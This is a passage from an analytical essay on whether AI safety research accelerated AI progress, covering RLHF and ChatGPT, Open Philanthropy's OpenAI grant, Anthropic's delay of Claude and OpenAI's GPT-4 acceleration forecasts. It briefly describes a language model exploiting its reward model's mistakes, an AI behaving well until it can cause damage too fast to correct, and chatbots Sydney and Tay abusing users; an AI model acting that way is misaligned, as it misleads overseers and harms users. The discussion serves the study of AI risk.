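Other researchers did hold back. In 2018 MIRI announced that it would keep its research private by default, because it feared that its results might also advance capabilities. Janus, a pseudonymous researcher who experimented with early language models, knew about chain-of-thought prompting more than a year before it became widely known. This technique improves a model's answers by having it write out intermediate steps. Ngo understands that Janus did not publicise it for fear of speeding up AI. Some members of EleutherAI also kept quiet about the technique while their group was openly building a copy of GPT-3. One of them replied to Ngo that it is unclear whether keeping quiet made any difference, and that he might not do it again.

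Jan Kulveit's research group in Prague, ACS, had a similar experience. At a retreat in early 2023, its members discussed giving language models space to work through a problem, and building software around the models so that they could act more independently. These looked like easy ways to make AI more capable, so the members wrote nothing down and went back to studying groups of AI agents. Kulveit writes that "you get ~zero credit for steps not taken", and thinks that pursuing the ideas could have made ACS larger and its members richer and better known. Instead, ACS struggled to keep people and raise money, although its funding improved in 2026.

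The replies include a possible remedy. A researcher could publish a hash, a short code that is computed from a document but reveals nothing about its contents, and release the document once somebody else had made the discovery. Anyone could then check that the researcher had the idea first. One contributor had considered this but thought that showing an idea was good would take careful writing and perhaps experiments, a lot of work for something the researcher intends never to use. Another pointed out that having an idea is usually a small part of making it work.

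Withholding a result also works only until someone else finds and publishes it. If five other groups each have a 30% chance of doing so in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. If only one group is close, it is 30%. Discovering chain-of-thought prompting took little more than access to a model and some patience, so many people could have done it. Measuring the scaling laws took computing power on OpenAI's scale and a willingness to train many models just to compare them. Fewer groups could do that, so a longer delay by OpenAI would probably have achieved more than Janus's silence did.

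### Estimating the size of the effect

A pre-mortem in January 2020 would very likely have found the right mechanism. An author asked to explain how the paper had made AI more dangerous would only have had to write that a competitor saw the graphs and bought more chips. If OpenAI really had withheld the results for six months, somebody there had probably thought of this already. But a list of causes would not have shown whether to expect a slight effect on competitors or a race costing hundreds of billions of dollars.

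A sign estimate needs a number for the expected acceleration. Suppose the paper has a 10% chance of persuading a major competitor that GPT-3 would otherwise have persuaded four months later. The expected acceleration is 0.4 months. If the chance is 30% and the competitor would otherwise have waited two years, it is 7.2 months, eighteen times as much. No evidence available in January 2020 could have settled which figures to use. Even Branwen, who saw the implications of GPT-3 more clearly than most, thought it unlikely that many organisations would change their approach, "much less kick off an 'arms race'". But within two years Google and DeepMind had both turned decisively towards scaling.

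The exercise could still have improved the decision, because the two answers differ mostly in what they assume about GPT-3. OpenAI would have seen that there was little point in agonising over the paper if it was going to announce the model in May anyway, and that it should consider the two releases together.

Consulting critics was harder than in the earlier cases. The people who could best predict how Google and DeepMind would respond worked there, and OpenAI could not ask them about the result without revealing it. OpenAI could have asked employees who had come from those companies, since they were already bound to secrecy and knew how their former employers decided what to fund. Two of them, Sutskever and Amodei, were among OpenAI's leaders.

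## Training language models on human feedback

GPT-3 wrote fluently but was awkward to use. It had learned to continue text, so it might respond to a question with more questions of the same kind. OpenAI largely fixed this with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method that safety researchers had developed as a first step towards controlling more powerful systems. Critics say the researchers' work also made language models good enough to sell, and so helped start the race that followed ChatGPT.

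In the usual version of RLHF, developers

1. have people write good answers to sample requests, and train the language model to imitate them, which is called supervised fine-tuning;
2. have the model write several answers to each of many new requests, and ask people which they prefer;
3. train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices by giving every answer a score;
4. train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

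If two answers score r₁ and r₂, the reward model predicts that a person will prefer the first with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

so a lead of one point means 73% and a lead of two means 88%.

The reward model makes mistakes, and a language model trained hard enough against it learns to exploit them. Developers therefore add a penalty, with strength β, for moving away from the starting model. The ideal result multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's reward score, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. If two answers start out equally likely and one scores a point higher, it ends up 2.7 times as likely as the other when β is 1, and 22,000 times as likely when β is 0.1. If the extra point was a mistake, the model trained with the weaker penalty will still almost always choose that answer over the other.

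### From backflips to ChatGPT

Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, defended the work he did on the method at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. He thought the simplest plausible way to align an AI was to have people judge its actions and train it to do what they rated highly. He expected this to run into trouble, because people can't always judge the consequences of an action, and an AI might behave well until it could do damage too quickly for anyone to correct. But before 2017 most machine-learning researchers he talked to thought human judgments were too expensive to train on, so they took no interest in these deeper problems. Christiano wanted to get the basic version working so that people would start on proposed fixes such as debate, in which AI systems argue with each other and a person judges.

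In the first results, published in June 2017, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 human comparisons. Christiano already planned to try language models next and hoped to finish in the first half of 2018. An early prototype wasn't promising enough to scale up, but Geoffrey Irving built a larger team, which completed its first language-model project in 2019. Christiano later took over the team and improved the method until it seemed ready for products. Other OpenAI staff used the method to make InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that followed instructions, which the company announced in January 2022.

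A second predecessor of ChatGPT was WebGPT, which could browse the internet. Ngo, who joined OpenAI in 2021, remembers its developer John Schulman presenting it as alignment work, roughly on the grounds that a model that can look things up will be more honest. This attracted several safety researchers. Someone on the team later described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web", because it kept the question-and-answer format and the RLHF but dropped the unreliable browsing.

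OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January, which made it the fastest-growing consumer application in history, according to a Reuters report quoted in the replies to *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. Google and Microsoft were soon competing openly over chatbots.

RLHF may also have sped up AI before any product used it, by giving safety researchers a reason to want larger models. Amodei said in 2019 that OpenAI wanted a language model strong enough for a meaningful conversation about human values, so that people could give it feedback. Irving recalled that the team struggled to make models follow instructions and then decided to "just make the language models stronger" (both quoted in *What just happened*). Christiano thinks safety researchers' involvement in training language models is a better argument against their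 work than anything about RLHF itself. Ngo believes Christiano opposed the push for larger models at OpenAI.

### Did ChatGPT need it?

Christiano argues that ChatGPT succeeded mainly because the public did not know how good language models had become. It was free, easy to use and built for conversation, whereas OpenAI had offered earlier models mostly to developers. He thinks supervised fine-tuning on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect, and that without ChatGPT the public would have learned how good the models were when GPT-4 came out in March 2023.

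Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disagreed in the replies. He saw RLHF as almost the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He argued that supervised fine-tuning would have taken far more work and given OpenAI less control over what the chatbot said. That control mattered, in his view, because offensive remarks had been the biggest problem with earlier chatbots.

Ngo sides with Habryka and cites OpenAI's announcement of InstructGPT. Raters preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from GPT-3, which had 175 billion. This may not answer Christiano, because InstructGPT had gone through supervised fine-tuning as well as RLHF, so the comparison isolates the effect of RLHF only if the larger model had also been fine-tuned. Ngo says that it had, but the sentence he quotes refers only to "GPT-3", which normally means the model before any such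 training. The AI safety researcher Beth Barnes pointed out that the smaller model may also have overfitted to its raters' tastes, and Ngo accepts that allowing for this could make its advantage much smaller.

Two other OpenAI models, text-davinci-002 and its successor text-davinci-003, allow a closer comparison. The older model learned to imitate answers that reviewers had rated highly, while the newer one learned from a reward model and came out a few days before ChatGPT. Christiano had seen tests that suggested a real but modest improvement. One commenter had found the older model unimpressive in conversation and thought ChatGPT was clearly better the day it came out. However, the two models may have had different training data, and even the older one relied on human ratings, so the comparison doesn't show how a chatbot would have done without human feedback.

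Habryka and Ngo also point to Sydney, the chatbot that Microsoft added to Bing in February 2023, which soon began abusing users. They say Microsoft trained it without RLHF, but Habryka was relying on a guess by Branwen. Sydney also repeated itself in ways that other models without RLHF did not, which suggests that Microsoft trained it badly.

One reply to Christiano explains much of this by suggesting that RLHF improves good answers only a little but does a lot to prevent bad ones. ChatGPT had about 13 million visitors a day in January 2023. If one visit in 10,000 had produced something appalling, there would have been 1,300 incidents a day; at one in a million, there would have been 13. A test of average quality would hardly detect that difference, but the difference could determine whether a company dares to keep a chatbot online. DeepMind had a similar experience with its chatbot, Sparrow.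 Demis Hassabis said afterwards that the raw models were not that compelling to talk to and that a real chatbot needed RLHF.

Christiano thinks somebody else would have developed the method anyway, and names Schulman as a likely person. Habryka replied that Schulman was also motivated by safety, and that the only other leading laboratory with its own RLHF system was Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had founded. DeepMind's work on Sparrow was not independent either, because Irving led it after moving there from OpenAI. These laboratories are therefore weak evidence of how soon people with no interest in safety would have developed the method. Without safety researchers, it could plausibly have arrived a year or two later, but a delay of decades is hard to believe because the idea is simple.

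### Days, weeks and new competitors

Christiano's wild guess is that his work on RLHF and early language models brought powerful AI forward by a few days. Habryka first estimated that ChatGPT's effect was $10 billion of extra investment in AI, which Christiano called unreasonable. But Habryka was counting all AI investment, which he put at $200 billion to $500 billion for 2023, and Christiano then accepted an increase of 2–5%. Christiano estimated that powerful AI would have come 1 to 4 weeks later without the release of ChatGPT. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks, mostly because he thought the extra money would go more directly towards AGI.

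Habryka attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF, which makes RLHF's share at least four to eight weeks. Christiano objected that crediting every important cause this generously would add up to far more than 100%. But counterfactual effects can add up to more than 100%, because an outcome can depend entirely on each of several causes, as when a company needed both of its founders.

If losing a year of preparation added two percentage points to the risk from AI (an invented figure), losing four to eight weeks would add 0.15 to 0.3 points, and losing three days would add less than 0.02. RLHF would not have to do much good to outweigh either. New competitors could matter more. In the 2013 race model, a third laboratory adds 11 points at high enmity, so even a 3% chance that RLHF brought one in would add 0.33 points, more than losing eight weeks would. Both men seem to have noticed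 this. Christiano suggested that more people entering the field was probably the more important effect, and Habryka's greatest worry besides the lost time was that Google and Microsoft were now racing.

The benefits are also uncertain. Christiano says RLHF helped researchers study harder problems and that later proposals such as debate build directly on it. But he concedes that most follow-up work did not go well with GPT-3 and seemed to start working only with later models, so researchers could have waited. He had expected debate to produce interesting results with models about a hundred times smaller than it turned out to need. Ngo is harsher, saying the promised next step more or less never came.

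### Testing the overhang argument

Christiano also applies the overhang argument to RLHF. He thinks that without RLHF, people would have underestimated AI for longer and then caught up abruptly. That would have left researchers less time with systems that are close to dangerous, and he expects most useful safety work to happen in that period.

A simple model shows what this depends on. Suppose that AI is close to dangerous when developers use 100 units of computing power and dangerous at 1,000. The world has 50 units in year 0, and this supply doubles every year. Developers use only one unit until an event like the release of ChatGPT leads them to expand. Their use then grows at a steady percentage rate for a year, until they are using everything available. The event comes either in year 0 or in year 4. In the second version, it also draws so much money into making chips that the supply triples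 every year from then on.

| | Years until AI is close to dangerous | Further years until it is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Supply always doubles, early wake-up | 1.0 | 3.3 |
| Supply always doubles, late wake-up | 4.6 | 0.3 |
| Supply triples after the wake-up, early | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| Supply triples after the wake-up, late | 4.6 | 0.3 |

The argument is plausible if the supply always doubles. The early wake-up then makes AI dangerous only about seven months sooner and gives researchers three more years with systems that are close to dangerous. It is the better choice if one of those years is worth at least 1.2 ordinary ones. If the wake-up makes the supply grow faster, AI becomes dangerous more than two years sooner, and researchers gain only a year and a half with such systems. Each of those years then has to be worth at least 2.4 ordinary ones for the early wake-up to be the better choice.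 Christiano might well accept that, but it is a much stronger claim.

The argument therefore needs some input, usually computing power, to grow at much the same rate whatever AI developers do. Spending since 2023 makes that hard to believe. Ngo cites figures showing that AI investment accounted for 39% of the growth in America's real GDP in the first nine months of 2025, and that five technology companies now spend more on capital projects than the whole world invests in producing oil and gas. Some of this money would have been invested without ChatGPT, but the total shows how strongly investors respond once AI looks profitable. One reply to Ngo is that chip factories are already at capacity and that more money won't produce better chips, or many more of them, any sooner. If so, the supply of chips would be close to fixed, as the argument needs, at least until the factories expand. Aschenbrenner's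 fund has just invested $400 million in relieving a bottleneck in chip production.

Ngo adds that safety researchers have used the argument to defend speeding up algorithms, investment and public understanding of AI, each time assuming that some other input would hold progress back. The argument can't hold for every input at once. He remembers Altman telling him in 2022 or 2023 that faster progress on algorithms would reduce the overhang of computing power. Ngo took this seriously until he heard that Altman also planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would increase that overhang.

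The replies disagree about what happens if AI begins to improve its own software. Ngo thinks that work justified by the hardware overhang would then have moved the world directly towards the danger. A defender answers that self-improvement would still be slower with fewer chips, so it had better start early. Someone else objects that it now looks likely to start just as investment in chips is rising fastest, which is about the worst possible time.

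Christiano says only that the overhang cancels most of the benefit of going slower. If RLHF brought ChatGPT forward by only a week, it used up at most about a week's worth of overhang.

### What people could have foreseen

| Warning | Date | Grade | Did the researchers know of it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's openness paper | 2017 | 0 | Not established |
| Shimi's questions about OpenAI | August 2020 | 1 | Ngo did |
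| Habryka's spoken and online arguments | From about 2021 | 2, if he remembers them correctly | Yes |

Only Bostrom's paper existed when the first RLHF results came out. It would have reassured the researchers, because he expected that laboratories could share safety techniques without harm. Shimi worried that OpenAI's work would inspire competitors but did not single out human feedback.

Habryka says he spent the two years before 2023 telling people, including Christiano, that RLHF was removing an obstacle to commercial use. He remembers Christiano answering that if this were true, people who only wanted more capable AI would already be working on it. The reply was sensible but turned out to be a poor guide. However, Habryka was writing after ChatGPT had succeeded, and he acknowledged that he might be misremembering. He suggested checking their old comments, and a dated comment in which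 he made this argument would settle the grade.

A pre-mortem in 2017 could have done better than any of these warnings. The team already planned to apply the method to language models, and had stressed in its first paper how cheap human feedback had become. If team members had been asked to explain how their work had made AI more dangerous, someone would very likely have written that it made AI more useful, so companies sold more of it and invested the profits in stronger systems. That would be a grade 2 warning, even if it didn't name the product.

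It would have been harder to name a mass-market chatbot as a possible result, because the language models of mid-2017 could barely hold a conversation. One clue was that Microsoft had withdrawn its chatbot Tay in March 2016, within a day of its launch, because users had got it to post racist messages. Training a model to say things people approve of was an obvious remedy, and someone who worked on commercial products might have seen this sooner than a safety researcher. By 2020, Christiano's team had a method that seemed ready for products and had GPT-3 to use it on, so the chatbot should have been easy to name.

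The team would probably have gone ahead anyway, since Christiano still defended RLHF in 2023, knowing that it made AI more useful. The team could have kept the work on small models, or kept the method from OpenAI's product staff until debate was ready too. Either choice would have reduced the influence the researchers hoped to have over how companies trained AI.

### Why insiders kept their doubts to themselves

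Ngo blames the lack of objections inside the laboratories on people avoiding criticism of their leaders, often by not letting themselves think badly of them. He includes himself. When he reread Shimi's post this year, he found that he had strongly downvoted it, and he thinks he did so because he feared alienating OpenAI. He can find no public criticism of the company that Christiano made while he worked there.

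The second habit was reasoning about small counterfactual effects. The future could go so many ways that a clever person can nearly always find one in which the work they already want to do helps. A favourite argument was that someone else would build it anyway. With RLHF, that person was usually another safety researcher, who could give the same excuse. Ngo thinks Christiano's retrospective shows the habit too, since its original version did not mention ChatGPT and it left out the InstructGPT result, though Christiano had helped write that paper.

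People sometimes objected. One commenter who was on OpenAI's reinforcement learning team remembers arguing at the time that the safety case for WebGPT was obviously bad. Someone who joined DeepMind's communications and policy staff in 2018 writes that the company coached researchers to dismiss questions about extinction as science-fiction alarmism, and that changing this took months of lobbying. So a researcher there could have had serious doubts and still said nothing in public.

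Sam Marks, who leads the Anthropic team that works on supervising AI systems too capable for people to check unaided, gave Ngo the most detailed reply. Marks would have made the same choices as Christiano and thinks most of Christiano's reasons have held up, except those about overhangs, which he calls "bad or half-baked". He thinks researchers had to try RLHF before debate, because otherwise nobody could tell whether any improvement came from the debate or just from the human ratings. He also thinks that almost any progress in alignment will make AI easier to sell, so Ngo would have to weigh this effect of RLHF against the good it did, not just show that it happened.

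Ngo answers that he can't evaluate those counterfactuals reliably and that his argument doesn't depend on them. He wants people to treat appeals to them as rationalisation unless the person making them has shown unusual integrity. Another commenter thinks this would exclude too many good plans, since anyone trying to improve the world has to guess what would happen otherwise. The rule would also exclude most sign estimates. A planner's motives are a good reason to have someone else check the estimate, but they don't show whether it is wrong.

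Others doubted that prestige was the motive, and some thought instead that people disagreed about how AI would develop. Christiano and Jacob Hilton both left OpenAI for a small organisation doing theoretical research, which is odd if they wanted prestige. Ngo replied that a few years at a famous laboratory may provide most of the available prestige. One person pointed out that Ngo's own criticism had won him plenty of approval.

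When a commenter told Ngo that Yudkowsky, no supporter of OpenAI, had liked the RLHF paper, Ngo said this moved him a bit towards thinking that the work had been "a reasonable bet at the time". Someone then corrected the commenter. Yudkowsky had praised a later paper on summarising text, because the researchers had realised that their method would break down if they pushed it too far, and had measured how far they could push it.

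## Three decisions where the risk was weighed in advance

The researchers who developed RLHF seem to have left no written estimate of how much it might speed up AI. In three other cases, the people in charge weighed some of the risk in advance. In 2017, Open Philanthropy published its reasons for funding OpenAI. In 2022, Anthropic held back a chatbot, apparently for fear of starting an AI race. Before releasing GPT-4 in 2023, OpenAI asked forecasters how the release would affect such a race.

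These cases help separate a failure to foresee harm from a failure to act on it. In a sign estimate's table of pathways, a planner who hasn't seen a risk leaves out its row, and one who underrates it enters too small a number. A planner may also get every number right and go ahead regardless. A pre-mortem can supply a missing row, and outside forecasters can correct a number, but neither can make anyone act on the total.

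A correct flag helps only if it changes the decision and the change prevents some of the harm. If the planner would act on the flag with probability a, and acting would remove b points of risk, the flag is worth ab points. For example, if the risk is five points, the best available action would remove a tenth of it (0.5 points), and the planner has a 10% chance of acting, the flag is worth 0.05 points.

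### A board seat for $30 million

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy (2017) explained why it was giving OpenAI $10 million a year for three years. Karnofsky, who then ran Open Philanthropy, would join OpenAI's board and, with one other member, oversee its work on safety and governance. Open Philanthropy expected the money itself to do some good, but its main reason for the grant was the partnership. It thought that if world-changing AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over events than groups that worked only on reducing risk. A close relationship would let Open Philanthropy encourage safety research at OpenAI, make such research more respectable elsewhere, and respond to developments that nobody could plan for.

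The main risk Open Philanthropy discussed was openness. It thought OpenAI's original plan to distribute AI broadly might reduce the danger, or might increase it if laboratories needed to keep breakthroughs secure. It listed Alexander's essay among its sources, so it knew of one of the best early warnings, but by 2017 it saw no clear disagreement left with OpenAI. It did not discuss whether its money or endorsement would speed up AI or intensify the competition with DeepMind, so its published reasoning scores 0 on acceleration.

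Someone at Open Philanthropy may still have thought of it. The write-up is a summary, and Open Philanthropy said that explaining its full thinking about the grant's size would be "prohibitively difficult". OpenAI's staff also reviewed the text before publication, which would have made it awkward to list the ways OpenAI might endanger the world.

Open Philanthropy visited OpenAI, talked to its leaders, and discussed the grant with other AI laboratories, safety organisations and its own technical advisers. But two of those advisers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, worked at OpenAI. Both shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. To its credit, Open Philanthropy disclosed these ties, but that did not make the advice independent. It also did not publish what the outside organisations had said, so readers cannot check whether those organisations objected or how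 Open Philanthropy answered.

Within days, Hoffman complained in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* that Open Philanthropy was committing Karnofsky's time as well as its own funds, though it did not think OpenAI was short of money. His argument about a race concerned OpenAI's existence rather than the grant, so it scores 1 as a warning that the grant would speed up AI, and it came too late.

The replies to Hoffman include counterarguments that Open Philanthropy might have heard. One person thought that AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, had done far more to start a race by humiliating countries where the game matters. Another pointed out that Facebook, Google Brain, Microsoft and Baidu all had research groups before OpenAI existed. Hoffman answered that if he was wrong to see only two serious contenders, so was Open Philanthropy, which had named OpenAI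 and DeepMind as the two organisations that best fitted its criteria. In the 2013 race model, the second laboratory adds much more risk than the fifth, so if Open Philanthropy was right about the field, it was strengthening the competitor whose presence added the most risk.

In *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, someone who had reviewed messages from 2016 and talked to Karnofsky sees effectively no chance that OpenAI would have failed to start without the grant. They think it more likely that OpenAI would have run short of money sooner, and so turned to investors and set up its for-profit arm before 2019. If that is right, the grant delayed OpenAI's commercialization, and a planner who counted "more money for OpenAI" as a harm would have got the direction of the effect wrong.

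Another contributor was less sure and compared OpenAI's research to drawing balls from an urn, where each draw cost $1 million and had a 1% chance of producing a winning ball. Thirty extra draws would raise the chance of at least one winner by 26 percentage points for a laboratory with no other money, by 9.5 points for one that could already afford 100 draws, and by practically nothing for one that could afford 1,000. OpenAI's donors had pledged $1 billion, but the pledges were not cash in hand, so the effect could be anywhere from practically nothing to 9.5 points.

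The endorsement may have mattered more than the money. A defender of the grant in *What did AI Safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs lead to?* thought its main drawback was that it encouraged people from the effective altruism movement to work at OpenAI. The same person guessed that such people had brought powerful AI forward by between six months and three years, though the grant was not responsible for most of them being there. If it accounted for 5% of their effect (an invented share), it brought powerful AI forward by between nine days and eight weeks. At the invented rate used for RLHF, two points of risk for each lost year, that would add 0.05 to 0.3 points. The board seat would have had to reduce risk by more than that to outweigh this harm.

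Karnofsky has since told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that faster progress leaves less time to prepare, which is bad, but that this isn't the only consideration. He doubted that OpenAI was a negative force, because he thought a company in its place would probably have cared less about the risks. His comments suggest that he saw the risk and thought it worth taking, whereas the 2017 write-up makes it look as if Open Philanthropy had missed it. Notes from the original discussions would show which is right.

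Karnofsky gave up the board seat in 2021, citing a potential conflict of interest because Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, had co-founded Anthropic. Helen Toner, who had once worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board that year. In November 2023 she and other directors fired Altman, who returned within days, and she left the board. A pre-mortem in 2017 might well have identified the risk that OpenAI's leaders would win a dispute with the board. That warning would have been more useful than one about acceleration. Refusing the grant might only have sent OpenAI to investors sooner, but Open Philanthropy could have asked for stronger rights before it paid.

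### Holding Claude back

Anthropic is the clearest case of a company acting on the fear of a race, though the evidence dates from after the decision. In *Core views on AI safety*, published in March 2023, more than three months after ChatGPT appeared, Anthropic said that it had trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in spring 2022 and had chosen to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. It also said that it generally kept its capabilities research private to avoid speeding up AI. Amodei, interviewed by Perrigo in 2024 for the TIME profile *Inside Anthropic*, described the decision not to release Claude as an attempt to avoid triggering a race.

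If Amodei's account is right, this is a grade 3 warning that the decision-maker gave himself in time. A private document from 2022 would make this more certain. Anthropic had other reasons to wait, including a desire for more testing and a staff of only about 50. But keeping such an impressive product off the market was expensive, so the decision was probably deliberate. Anthropic did let some outside researchers use Claude from 2022, according to its *Prioritising research on risks posed by AI*.

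The delay gained little time. OpenAI released ChatGPT about three months after Amodei's decision, and Anthropic released Claude the following March. NDTV reported that Amodei told an Indian podcaster in February 2026 that the world had "probably" gained a few months and that Anthropic had probably given up the lead in consumer AI. Perrigo estimated that the decision likely cost billions of dollars.

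If each of a company's rivals has a 10% chance of releasing a similar product in any month, the expected delay from holding back is 10 months with one rival, about five with two and about two and a half with five. Amodei remembers that "a couple of other companies" could see how powerful the models were, so he might reasonably have expected a delay of half a year.

A race that starts three months later doesn't delay dangerous AI by three months, either. Christiano's and Habryka's guesses about how much ChatGPT's release sped up powerful AI ranged from one to 16 weeks. If those guesses carry over to Anthropic's delay, the delay reduced risk by 0.04 to 0.6 points at the same invented rate. This also assumes that Claude would have caused as much excitement as ChatGPT did, which is far from certain because few people had heard of Anthropic.

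Anthropic may also have spurred OpenAI without releasing anything. In an online argument about Anthropic's strategy, one critic had the impression that OpenAI's staff had heard about Claude's abilities, and put a 30% probability on the theory that OpenAI built ChatGPT largely because somebody there had seen or heard about a demonstration. The reply was that an unreleased model speeds up AI less than a public launch does, even if news of it leaks. That seems right, but a leak can still speed up AI, so a laboratory worried about races has to consider the effects of training a model even if it doesn't release it.

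Holding Claude back may also have made AI less safe, if one believes that Anthropic was the more careful company. Suppose that the risk would have been one point lower if Anthropic had led the consumer market instead of OpenAI, and that holding Claude back gave up a 30% chance of this. The expected loss is 0.3 points, well within the estimated range of the gain. ChatGPT also alerted regulators to dangers that Amodei had worried about for years, and this would have happened later if chatbots had stayed unreleased for longer. Amodei told Perrigo that he suspected he had done the right thing, "but it's not totally clear-cut".

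*Decoding Intentions*, an October 2023 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, treats the delay as a costly signal, meaning a statement or action that leaves the sender worse off if they fail to follow through. The report credits Anthropic with showing it was willing to avoid the frantic corner-cutting that ChatGPT seemed to provoke. But the signal could not have restrained the public race in 2022, when hardly anyone outside the industry knew Claude existed. At most, it made Anthropic's later promises more believable.

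### What became of the restraint

People soon read more into the decision than Anthropic had promised. In the replies to *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, one person reported hearing from an employee that the company wanted to stay near the front in capabilities but not at it, to avoid speeding up the race. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3, which was by some measures the most capable AI system available to the public. Many people who followed the company thought it had broken a commitment. Others answered that these people had inferred the commitment from a few private conversations and a line in a blog post. In CSET's terms, Anthropic had never tied its hands, because it had made no public promise that would be embarrassing to break.

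Anthropic defends building frontier models on the grounds that some dangers may appear only in very capable systems, and that methods such as debate work only on large ones. In *Core views* it also acknowledged that research motivated by safety could speed up the deployment of dangerous technology, and said it must make every effort to avoid this. Amodei also argues that a safety-minded company can start a "race to the top" by making its rivals copy its precautions. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic pledged not to release AI above certain capability levels without adequate safeguards. Amodei could point to some success, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind both published similar policies.

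Critics reply that each new frontier model adds to the pressure on everyone else. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, told Perrigo that voluntary policies could "easily fall by the wayside to the profit motive" unless governments backed them up. Anthropic weakened its pledge less than two years later, in February 2026. TBPN Digest's *Anthropic dials back core safety commitments* (2026) reports that the company cited competition and the lack of federal regulation. Heidy Khlaaf, quoted in the AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, said the company was dropping a "veneer of safety".

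Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge*, citing Axios, reports that under the revised policy Anthropic will hold back a dangerous model only while it believes it has a significant lead. The leading team in the 2013 race model behaves similarly, dropping precautions as its lead shrinks. Anthropic presumably still remembers why it held Claude back in 2022, but it now says in advance that it may see the danger and still not wait, because being the only developer to wait would achieve too little.

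According to *The Deferral Trap*, Anthropic held back another model in April 2026. It gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners because the model was so good at finding ways to attack computer systems. The partners could use the time to repair their defences before other developers caught up. A delay of a few months therefore had a definite use, which the months gained in 2022 mostly lacked.

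### Forecasts for GPT-4

OpenAI came closest to making a sign estimate with outside help. The *GPT-4 System Card*, the safety document released with the model in March 2023, defined "acceleration risk" as the danger that racing would lower safety standards, spread bad norms and bring advanced AI sooner. OpenAI recruited forecasters to predict how changes to the launch's timing, its publicity and the way OpenAI sold access would affect concrete indicators of this risk. It chose them for their records in forecasting competitions rather than their knowledge of the AI industry.

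They predicted that waiting another six months would reduce acceleration, and that a quieter launch than GPT-3's would too. OpenAI did not publish the indicators, the number of forecasters, any probabilities, the size of the expected effects or what the forecasters concluded about ways of selling access. A separate evaluation found that GPT-4 was most likely to affect other countries by increasing demand there for competing products. OpenAI called its methods for forecasting acceleration experimental.

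The forecasters named the harm and the ways it could happen, so their warning scores 2. Unlike most warnings in these cases, it came before the launch and certainly reached the people in charge.

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, without the extra six months and with a live-streamed demonstration. In the card, it partly addressed the question of publicity, saying recent launches had shown that quiet communications were of limited use when a product had new and accessible capabilities. It presumably meant ChatGPT, which it had presented as a modest research preview. It gave no reason for rejecting the delay, so outsiders can't tell whether it thought the benefit was too small or thought it was large and launched anyway.

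OpenAI did claim to have waited already. In the first version of the card, it said that concern about acceleration was one reason it had spent eight months on safety research, risk assessment and improvements. Later versions change this to six months and add that some safety work began earlier. Six months appears to be the final figure, because it is still in a version that mentions DALL-E 3, an image generator OpenAI released later in 2023. That version and the first both date the preparations from early August 2022, a little over seven months before the launch.

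Much of that time may have been ordinary product development rather than delay. Commenters on *GPT-4′s release was delayed by ~8 months* suspected that OpenAI was counting the usual work of making a raw language model useful as part of the delay. One said that OpenAI had an RLHF-trained version some months before the release, but that it was much worse in most respects than the one it launched. If so, the wait improved the product as well as its safety, and OpenAI might have waited nearly as long without worrying about a race.

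Delaying GPT-4 by a further six months might have achieved more than Anthropic's restraint did. Anthropic had been about three months ahead of ChatGPT, while Claude 3 didn't beat GPT-4 until a year after GPT-4's release. OpenAI could therefore have waited until September 2023 with less danger that someone else would launch an equal model first. But the race had already begun. Anthropic released Claude on the same day as GPT-4, and Google was hurrying to answer ChatGPT. Microsoft had also been running a version of GPT-4 inside Bing since February, so a real delay would have required Microsoft to withdraw a product.

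Later events can't show whether the forecasters were right about the delay, because it never happened. Google merged its two AI laboratories the month after the launch, and Chinese companies' heavy investment in large language models that year looks like the foreign demand that OpenAI's evaluation had predicted, but ChatGPT had set off both responses before GPT-4 came out. OpenAI could still let people score half of the exercise by publishing the forecasters' figures for the launch it chose, which anyone could compare with what happened.

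ChatGPT seems to have had no such review. CSET's researchers suggest that OpenAI saw no need for detailed safety testing because the underlying model, GPT-3.5, was already in wide use. They also thought ChatGPT's success had overshadowed any evidence the GPT-4 card gave of OpenAI's commitment to safety. Toner co-wrote the report while on OpenAI's board. Altman reportedly objected to what it said about the company shortly before the board fired him.

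OpenAI therefore forecast the effects of the launch that looked important, but apparently not those of ChatGPT, the launch that started the frenzy. The most likely failure with ChatGPT is that nobody at OpenAI saw the risk, although Amodei says another laboratory had seen it a few months earlier in a very similar product. If the newness of the underlying technology is what triggers a review, the review will miss a familiar model released in a more convenient form. It would be better to base the trigger on how many new people a launch could reach.

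The forecasts for GPT-4 would also have had more influence if OpenAI had decided beforehand what result would make it wait. For example, it could have promised to delay the launch if the forecasters expected a six-month delay to push back a rival's comparable model by at least three months. OpenAI's charter includes a promise to stop competing with another project that has such a trigger, typically a better-than-even chance that the project will succeed in building AGI within two years. OpenAI quoted this promise in a footnote to its discussion of acceleration, but the promise placed no limit on the launch of GPT-4.

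## Warnings that did not come true

Four years before GPT-4, OpenAI had already delayed a launch because it feared misuse. On 14 February 2019 it announced GPT-2 but released only a version 8% of the full model's size. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained that people might use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and mass-produce abusive posts, spam and phishing emails. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure it was right.

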